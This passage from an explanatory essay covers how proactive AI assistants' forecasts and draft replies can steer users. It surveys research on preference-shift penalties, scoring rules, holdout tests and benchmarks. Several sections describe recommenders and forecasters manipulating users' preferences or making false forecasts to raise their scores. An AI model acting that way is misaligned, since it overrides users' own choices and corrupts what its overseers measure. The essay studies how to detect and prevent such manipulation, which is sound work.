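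They illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent trained with a path-specific objective calculates its score as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

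For Ruth, the developers would score all ten invitations by the tastes she would have had without the drafts. Refusal drafts would then earn 0.4 points each, or 4 in total, and acceptance drafts would still earn 6. The assistant could adapt if her tastes changed for another reason, but it would earn no extra points by changing them itself.

The method needs a believable simulation of how Ruth would have developed without the assistant. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects they want to measure, so developers have to add assumptions. Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent the change. In their version of the news simulation, the method only slowed the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw.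 The approach is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might qualify. A person's evening habits seem less stable to me, because small conveniences can easily change them.

A stronger measure is to penalise the preference change itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past interactions to infer users' preferences and predict how a new recommender would change them. They compare the predicted shifts with "safe" ones, such as those that would occur if recommendations were random. The penalty is the difference between how much people engage with the recommended items and how much they would have engaged with the same items after a safe shift.

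Suppose Ruth's tastes would have stayed the same without the assistant. After the first three refusal drafts, she sends 90% of them instead of 40%, a difference of 0.5 points on each of the remaining seven invitations. The full penalty is therefore 3.5, which cuts the refusals' total from 7.5 to 4, the same as under the path-specific objective. A developer could also apply only part of the penalty, and anything above 43% of it would make acceptance drafts the better policy.

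In simulations, the predictions of preference change were almost as good as if the researchers had known the true rules. On their safety measure, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning for long-term engagement did 35% worse than a short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty.

These users were simulated too, and the method assumes that developers know how people's choices reflect their preferences. That assumption is doubtful for an assistant, since Ruth may send a draft because it is convenient. The penalty is also deliberately cautious and applies to any large departure from the safe shifts. If Ruth asked for help seeing more of her friends and came to enjoy going out, the assistant would lose points for having helped her. Random recommendations are also a questionable baseline. A feed can show random videos, but without an assistant there would be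 an empty reply box rather than a random reply to Tom, so the empty box would make more sense as a baseline.

### Scoring rules for forecasts that affect outcomes

Other researchers have left preferences alone and changed how the forecast is scored. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it believes. Squared error works this way when the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the forecast can affect the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is almost never one that comes true as stated. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5–10 percentage points were common.

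They also show how to limit the error. Every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex curve, and the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by the curve's slope and divided by its curvature. For a yes-or-no forecast, developers can choose a curve with a great deal of curvature for its slope. Take the earlier example in which a displayed probability *q* leads a share *r* = 0.3 + 0.5*q* of users to decline. Squared error favours displaying 1. An exponential curve gives the expected score

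e^(*Kq*) × [1 + *K*(*r* − *q*)]

and the best number to display is then 0.6 + 1/*K*. If *K* is 10, the assistant displays 70% and 65% of users decline. If *K* is 100, it displays 61% and 60.5% decline.

The rule removes the reward for exaggerating, but not the steering that even an honest public forecast causes. With *K* at 100, scores for high forecasts are vastly larger than those for low ones, which would probably make training very difficult. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule can remove the reward for exaggerating when a forecast has more than two possible outcomes, such as accepting, declining and suggesting lunch. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposes a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model where users can audit the forecasts.

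Hudson instead starts by asking for a separate forecast for each thing the assistant might do. Suppose Ruth wants to see more of her friends. If the assistant shows no draft, she goes to half the dinners, and if it shows a draft refusal, she goes to a quarter. A forecasting model predicts both figures, and the assistant picks the option with more dinners. Since each forecast specifies what the assistant does, the assistant can't make it false by acting on it.

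The forecasting model can still raise its expected score by giving a false forecast for the option that would score worse. With a logarithmic score, accurate forecasts lead the assistant to show no draft, and the model's expected score is −0.69. If the model falsely forecasts that Ruth would go to only a fifth of the dinners without a draft, the assistant shows the refusal. Her behaviour is then easier to predict, and the model's expected score rises to −0.56. Hudson takes these numbers from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem with a single forecaster.

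Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and reward each with its own accuracy score minus the other's. Making Ruth more predictable now raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. If one understates how often she goes out when she is shown no draft, the other can report the true figure. The assistant, which uses the more favourable forecast for each option, then shows no draft, and the accurate forecaster scores higher. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can do better by changing its report, the decision-maker ends up with the option they most prefer. In small experiments, this training prevented manipulation and, when a model had already learned to manipulate, removed the behaviour faster than simply taking away the reward for it.

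The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and that the assistant knows which outcome Ruth prefers. For most invitations, her preference is what the assistant is trying to find out. The forecasters are also scored only on the option the assistant takes. If the assistant always shows a draft, nobody can check the forecast of what she would do without one, so the assistant would have to withhold some drafts anyway.

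*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adds that separate forecasts remove the influence only if they can affect the outcome solely through the assistant's action. If Ruth also saw the predicted percentages, they could sway her directly. Even when that condition holds, ordinary scoring rules can reward false forecasts, because the forecasts affect which option gets taken and scored.

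One of their solutions is to score a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the true probabilities. A forecast of 60% when 60% of people decline would then score as well as a forecast of 100% when everyone does, so making people more predictable would not improve the score. But for a yes-or-no outcome, such an estimate needs at least two independent replies made under the same conditions. Ruth answers Tom's email once, so developers would have to take the second reply from another invitation, or from someone they assume is like her.

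## How to test whether a forecast fulfilled itself

Ruth answers Tom's email only once, so nobody can find out how the draft affected her reply. But a developer whose users receive thousands of invitations can find out what drafts do on average if the assistant sometimes makes a forecast and keeps it hidden. The developer can then compare the replies of users who saw a draft with the replies of those who didn't. The scores developers normally collect can't replace that comparison.

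### Two assistants with the same scores

Suppose two assistants each draft a refusal to every invitation. Assistant A has busy users, 70% of whom would decline anyway, and its drafts don't affect anyone's decision. Assistant B has the users from the first invitation example. Without a draft, 40% of them would decline, but half of the others decline because of the drafts.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
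|---|---|---|
| Would decline unprompted | 70% | 40% |
| Decline after seeing the draft | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the forecast "decline" | 70% | 70% |
| Result when the assistant states a 70% chance of refusal | 70% decline | 70% decline |
| Acceptance rate, if everyone who declines sends the draft | 70% | 70% |

The two assistants have identical accuracy, calibration and acceptance rates. They differ only in the top row, which neither developer can observe. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in forecasts of demand and illness, where a low error may mean either that the model represented the process accurately or that the system pushed the process towards the forecast. A high error can also mislead, as it did when the hospital in the earlier example prevented a readmission.

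*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a medical model whose forecasts harm patients by fulfilling themselves can keep good discrimination after release. Discrimination, a common measure of such models, is how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model that helps doctors prevent deaths, however, may seem to get worse.

Calibration is more informative if developers check the same model before and after release, without retraining it. The paper proves that a model that is calibrated both times hasn't improved treatment decisions, because nothing relevant has changed. For an assistant, the same result would be good news, because it suggests that showing the forecast hasn't changed what users want. In the earlier example where 30% of users decline unprompted, displaying 0.3 raises refusals to 45%, so the forecast is immediately 15 points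 too low. Retraining the model would hide this error. Even without retraining, the rise might be seasonal, so developers also need a comparison group from the same weeks.

### Hiding the forecast at random

The basic test uses a *holdout*, a randomly chosen set of occasions or users for which the assistant makes a forecast but does not show it or act on it. For example, software that drafts replies to invitations can store a forecast for each invitation, choose at random whether to show the draft, and record the user's reply. Developers then compare how often the forecasts come true with and without the draft.

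For assistant B, a prediction of "decline" comes true 70% of the time when users see the draft and 40% when they don't, so showing the draft accounts for 30 points. For assistant A, the rate is 70% either way. The rate when users don't see the draft is also the better measure of how well an assistant predicts what its users would choose on their own.

Drafts have to be hidden at random. Otherwise the groups may differ because the model told people apart correctly rather than because the drafts influenced them, as Gower-Winter and Krempl explain in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026).

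Developers also have to count the invitations that nobody answers. People probably leave more invitations unanswered when no draft appears, and dropping those would leave only the more decisive users in the "hidden" group. For the same reason, an invitation with a draft should stay in the "shown" group even if Ruth never looked at it.

The result is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel. In the hundred invitations at the start, the forecasts came true 80 times with drafts and would have come true 65 times without them. From those two figures alone, a developer could work out that the drafts moved between 15 and 35 replies towards the forecast and between 0 and 20 away from it. The gap also excludes forecasts that only save typing, as a measure of steering should.

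### Designs that answer further questions

Hiding drafts shows how much they matter, but not whether a different draft would have worked just as well. Developers can find out by randomly showing some users a plausible alternative. In Gower-Winter and Krempl's test, for example, software picks one of two predictions for each case at random, with equal odds, whatever a model would have predicted. In the invitation example, 70% of users decline when they get a refusal draft and 80% accept when they get an acceptance draft. Those figures add up to 150%, so at least 50% of users would have followed whichever draft they got. For them, the forecast was arbitrary in Biggs's sense, since a different one would also have come true.

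Developers can distinguish undecided users from those who have made up their minds by asking some users what they intend to do before the draft appears, with buttons for "going", "not going" and "not sure". If the drafts sway only those who press "not sure", they are helping to form preferences rather than overriding settled ones. But asking can also change what people do, since someone who has just pressed "going" may want to be consistent. The test therefore needs four groups: question and draft, question only, draft only, and neither. Suppose the draft sways 30% of people who weren't asked but only 10% of those who were. Asking first would then be a good safeguard, but a developer who studied only the people who were asked would badly underestimate the drafts' effect on everyone else.

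The assistant can also make two forecasts for each invitation, one for what Ruth will do if she sees the draft and one for what she will do if she doesn't. Boeken and colleagues study separate forecasts of this kind. Developers can check both forecasts with a holdout, and the difference between them predicts how much a draft would steer her. The assistant could then hold back the drafts that are likely to steer her most.

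To look for a preference shift, developers can withdraw drafts from some users after several months and compare those users with people who never had drafts. If 46% of those who lost their drafts still decline, against 40% of those who never had them, a 6-point difference remains after the withdrawal, through either a change of taste or habit. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) used a simpler design, giving 18 people a browser extension with its suggestions disabled for one week and enabled for the next two. Everyone switched at the same time, so a change in how they searched could have come from their coursework or the novelty of the tool. Because the suggestions stayed on until the end, the study couldn't measure whether any change would have lasted without them.

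Developers can also count how often people reverse a choice, for example by telling Tom the next day that they can come after all, and ask a week later whether they would decide the same way. People also regret decisions they made unaided, so developers should compare users who saw drafts with users who didn't. A small difference is only weak evidence that the drafts had no effect, because it is awkward to ask for a dinner invitation back, and in the choice-blindness experiments people defended choices they had never made.

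### How many invitations the test needs

The number depends mostly on the size of the effect. If a forecast comes true with probability *p*₁ when hidden and *p*₂ when shown, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is for a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and has 80% *power*, meaning it detects a real effect of that size four times out of five.

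| Comes true when hidden | Comes true when shown | Occasions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 40 |
| 65% | 80% | 135 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 52% | 9,800 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many occasions, so a 2-point effect requires about 10,000 in each group. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives only about 4,800 because it calculates the sample size at which a typical result just reaches statistical significance. A test of that size would miss a real 2-point effect about half the time.

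Ruth gets perhaps thirty dinner invitations a year. If the assistant showed her a draft reply to fifteen of them and hid the draft for the other fifteen, a test could reliably detect only an effect of about 45 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point effect would take about 20,000 invitations, or more than 650 years. If she answers 60 ordinary emails a day, she would reach 20,000 replies in eleven months. Developers can therefore test how suggestions affect one person's small, frequent choices, but not the rare ones that matter most to her. For those they have to pool data from many users, and an average effect of 2 points might mean that everyone is slightly suggestible or that a few people are very suggestible.

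If developers hide every draft from some users instead of hiding individual drafts, they need still more data, because one person's replies resemble each other. Suppose each user gets 50 invitations and the correlation between any two of a user's replies is 0.05. Each group then needs 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many invitations, or about 34,500 from 690 users.

Some effects are too small to detect with any realistic number of observations. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data for men, position had a tiny but statistically significant effect, but the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. They call such cases *regions of indistinguishability*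 and suggest that where an effect is subtle and testing is costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model. That seems too strict for email drafts, but a developer who finds no effect should say how large an effect the test could have missed.

### When earlier drafts reach the holdout

The drafts Ruth saw on Monday can still affect her reply on Friday, even if the software hides Friday's draft. Suppose 40% of people decline if they have never seen a draft. Among people who usually get drafts, 70% decline when they see one and 50% decline when the software hides it. Comparing those two rates gives an effect of 20 points, but the total effect is 30 because earlier drafts had already raised the rate from 40% to 50%. To measure both the immediate effect and the effect of earlier drafts, developers have to hide some drafts from everyone and all drafts from a few people.

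Other people's drafts can affect even those who never get drafts themselves. Tom may invite Ruth less often because his other friends' assistants keep declining. And a user accustomed to drafts may put off answering when none appears, so a missing draft isn't quite the same as never having had an assistant.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging its results. They built a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 volunteers installed. Each time a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, moved or hid items according to a randomly chosen arrangement, and revealed the page, usually within about 40 milliseconds. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

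The researchers had to assume that a rearranged page didn't change how people behaved in later searches. They kept the changes small enough that volunteers in an initial test didn't seem to notice them, and showed anyone who repeated a search the same arrangement. They also discarded the data from each person's first four days, when people might have been thinking about the study. The European Commission had to abandon an earlier experiment on Bing after a week because users noticed that the results had got worse.

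When Google's top result stayed in first place, people clicked on it 43% of the time. When the extension swapped it with the second result, that fell to 24%. Swapping it with the third result cut its clicks by more than half. Whichever result came first got the most clicks, so the data for a search engine that learned only from clicks could support any of these rankings. But Google's ranking wasn't arbitrary, because its original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

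Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they trusted, so the volunteers may not be typical, and clicking on a search result is a smaller commitment than agreeing to an evening out. The study is useful here because it didn't need Google's or Microsoft's cooperation. An outside researcher could write a similar extension to hide or swap the drafts in a web-based email program, although this would be much harder for an assistant that acts inside a phone or on a company's servers.

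### When developers can't switch the forecast off

Some predictions feed into so much other software that nobody knows how it would behave without them. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding a little random noise to each live prediction and checking whether the noise affects the next one. Suppose an assistant displays the chance that each user will decline. The developers raise a random half of the displayed figures by 5 points and lower the rest by 5. If the assistant's next forecasts are on average 2 points higher for users who saw a raised figure than for the rest, a 10-point difference in the display has caused a 2-point difference later, and the feedback strength is 0.2. Because the noise is random, only feedback could connect it to the later forecasts.

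Adding small noise to the forecasts disturbs users very little, but it requires many cases and shows only what happens close to the forecasts the system already makes. A draft either appears or doesn't, so noise would matter only where it pushed a forecast across the threshold for showing one. The method also detects a change in later forecasts, which might come from a biased record rather than a change in what users want.

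A forecast can also change which cases arrive, as when Tom stops inviting Ruth. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by forcing the software's predictions. For a block of a fixed number of cases, the software predicts "yes" for one range of some feature and "no" for the other, then swaps them for the next block. If a prediction attracts more cases like the ones that received it, cases in the range given that prediction should become more common during the block. In simulations, longer blocks worked better because a feedback loop needs time to develop, but ordinary changes over time could hide the effect, and the test raised false alarms in up to a fifth of runs. Few users would tolerate weeks of deliberately uninformed predictions from an assistant, so the method suits the order of items in a list better than replies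 to friends.

### What the logs can reveal

Many developers have months of logs but no holdout. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that such logs generally can't reveal the effect of a forecast if the assistant always makes the same forecast from the same information. Because Ruth's past refusals determine the draft, the log can't show whether her habits or the draft led her to decline, and a larger log of the same kind doesn't help.

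The paper describes three situations in which logs can be enough. In one, the forecasts already contain some randomness, perhaps because the software adds noise to protect privacy. People with the same history then sometimes get different forecasts, as they would in a randomized experiment.

Another test compares users just above and just below a threshold. Suppose the assistant drafts a refusal only when it puts the chance of one at 80% or more. If 78% of users just below the threshold decline and 88% of those just above it do, the draft probably caused most of the jump, because the two groups are otherwise nearly identical. *Performative Power* draws on an earlier study that used this kind of design on search advertisements. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the top one added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase. For Ruth's assistant, the comparison would not reliably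 show how a draft affects users with a 40% chance of declining, unless a draft has the same effect on everyone. That is unlikely, since a draft can hardly change the decision of someone who is already certain.

The last situation requires the forecasting model to be more complex than the behaviour it predicts. If people's unprompted refusals would rise in a straight line with their past refusals, but the forecasts follow a curve, then a similar curve in the replies must come from the forecasts. The weakness is that developers have to assume the straight line, because the log contains no unprompted replies to check it against.

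All three methods require a record of both the forecast and the reply. Xie and colleagues propose that developers store the model version, its forecast, the rule that turned the forecast into an action, the action, any human override and what happened next. This log still doesn't contain what would have happened if the system had acted differently. That is even harder to work out when effects are delayed, because one action can change everything that follows. Developers then need either to vary the system's actions deliberately or to model explicitly how one state leads to the next. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) likewise treats the distribution of outcomes as depending on both time and the model, since people take a while to respond.

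Xie and colleagues offer a research agenda and no experiments, but one of their ideas would be easy to adopt. They propose labeling each observation in an agent's memory as independent of the system, a response to it, or an unresolved mixture of the two. The note that Ruth prefers quiet evenings would be labeled a mixture.

### What current benchmarks score

Three benchmarks cover parts of the problem, and none measures influence on a user.

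*Act2Intention* comes closest to testing whether a model correctly predicts what people intend. Part of its data comes from the phones of 90 people, who typed a short statement of their intention when they switched apps in March and April 2024. Language models generated the rest. In the prediction task, a model is given a user's earlier intentions, a profile and the time, and must predict the next intention. As with LongNAP's recordings, the forecasts can't have influenced the answers. That makes the benchmark a fair test of forecasting, but a model with a perfect score could still be very persuasive once it started making suggestions.

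*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProActEval, a benchmark of 200 scenarios. In each, a simulated user works through a fixed list of needs and skips any that the assistant has already met. The paper's proactive assistant finished in 14.8% fewer turns than one that waited for requests. Because the list never changes, an assistant can't raise its score by changing what the user wants, but the benchmark also can't show whether the assistant would steer real people. For example, a real user who asked about a meeting room might end up wanting catering because the assistant mentioned it.

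*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) looks more directly at respect for users. It uses 500 simulated requests for each of six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user, and another model marks the replies. In the most relevant part, "Avoid Value Manipulation", a user cares about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, and must choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. The assistant loses marks if it pushes the user towards the ordinary benefit. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this part.

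Those marks describe what an assistant wrote and don't measure its effect on anyone. The users have also already stated what they value, but drafts probably have the most influence on people who haven't made up their minds. An assistant could respect every stated preference for palindromes and still lead Ruth to decline dinner.

A benchmark for undecided users would also have to allow for questions with no single right answer. In October 2026, An, Xuan and colleagues pointed out in *Vision* that someone who chooses inconsistently may have no fixed preference, rather than one the assistant lacks the data to find. The researchers would judge proactive assistants on more than calibration, including how often they interrupt, how easily users can correct them and how they treat preferences that vary. If Ruth accepts half of Tom's invitations for no particular reason, the right forecast is a 50%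 chance that she accepts. An assistant that gets her to decline 90% of them has become more accurate by making her choices less variable.

### Simulated users and self-reports

Simulated users are cheap and can be tested repeatedly. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, used a thousand of them to train and test a proactive assistant before trying it on 34 people. They acknowledge that simulated behaviour depends on the underlying model, the persona and the prompt. This is a serious flaw in a test of influence, because developers want to know the size of the effect. In the experiment on product choices described earlier, AI models almost always took the default. Simulated Ruths built on those models would probably make drafts look far more influential than they are.

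Simulation is more useful for checking the test itself. Developers can program simulated users to follow a draft 10% of the time, run the whole analysis and see whether it recovers that rate. They can then set the rate to zero and count how often the analysis still finds an effect.

Asking real people has different problems. The 34 participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted to them over several sessions. The assistant may have been learning what they wanted, or they may have been coming to want what it offered. People also misjudge their own reasons. In the 2026 experiment on when people want AI to draft their emails, participants ranked urgency as their most important reason, although it hardly affected their choices. Rules based on their stated reasons predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 61.3% for rules based on the choices themselves.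 The difference is modest and the choices were hypothetical, but if people can't say why they want a draft, they are unlikely to know how much the draft changed their answer.

Self-reports are still the only direct evidence of regret and of what someone hoped for. They work best as an outcome to compare between randomly chosen groups. Asking users in each group whether they are glad they declined is more informative than asking whether the assistant influenced them.

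### A test to run before and after release

A developer could combine these methods as follows. The percentages and periods are suggestions.

1. Decide on the outcome, the smallest effect that would matter and the response to finding it. For example, if drafts change the answer to more than 3% of invitations, replace them with two equal buttons.
2. Run the assistant silently for a month for users who agree to it. Store its forecasts and show none of them. Their accuracy is the baseline against unprompted choices.
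3. Run the analysis on simulated users with a known effect, then with no effect.
4. Run a trial in which chance gives each user no draft, the forecast draft or a plausible alternative. Ask half the people in each group for their aim before anything appears.
5. After release, keep 5% of users without drafts for at least six months. For everyone else, hide one draft in ten.
6. Report accuracy on hidden drafts beside accuracy on shown ones, separately for invitations, purchases and routine replies. Thousands of confirmed appointments could otherwise bury an effect on dinners.
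7. After six months, withdraw drafts from a random group, and compare its later choices, reversals and regrets with those of the users who never had drafts.
8. Repeat the test for each new version, and choose between versions by their accuracy on hidden drafts and the time they save, not by their acceptance rate.

A company of modest size can run this test. With 10,000 users who each get thirty invitations a year, hiding one draft in ten gives about 2,500 hidden drafts and 22,500 shown each month. That is enough to detect an average effect of about 3 points in a month and about 1 point in a year. The main drawback is that users sometimes have to write a reply themselves.

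Users should know about the test, but a notice beside each missing draft might change their answer by telling them that the assistant had made a prediction. Explaining the test in general terms when they install the assistant, and letting them opt out, avoids most of that problem. People who opt out may differ from the rest, so the results apply only to those who stay in.

An assistant that sends replies by itself also needs a holdout, a set of occasions when it leaves the email for Ruth to answer. Developers shouldn't test such an assistant by having it send random alternatives, because one could leave Tom waiting at the restaurant.
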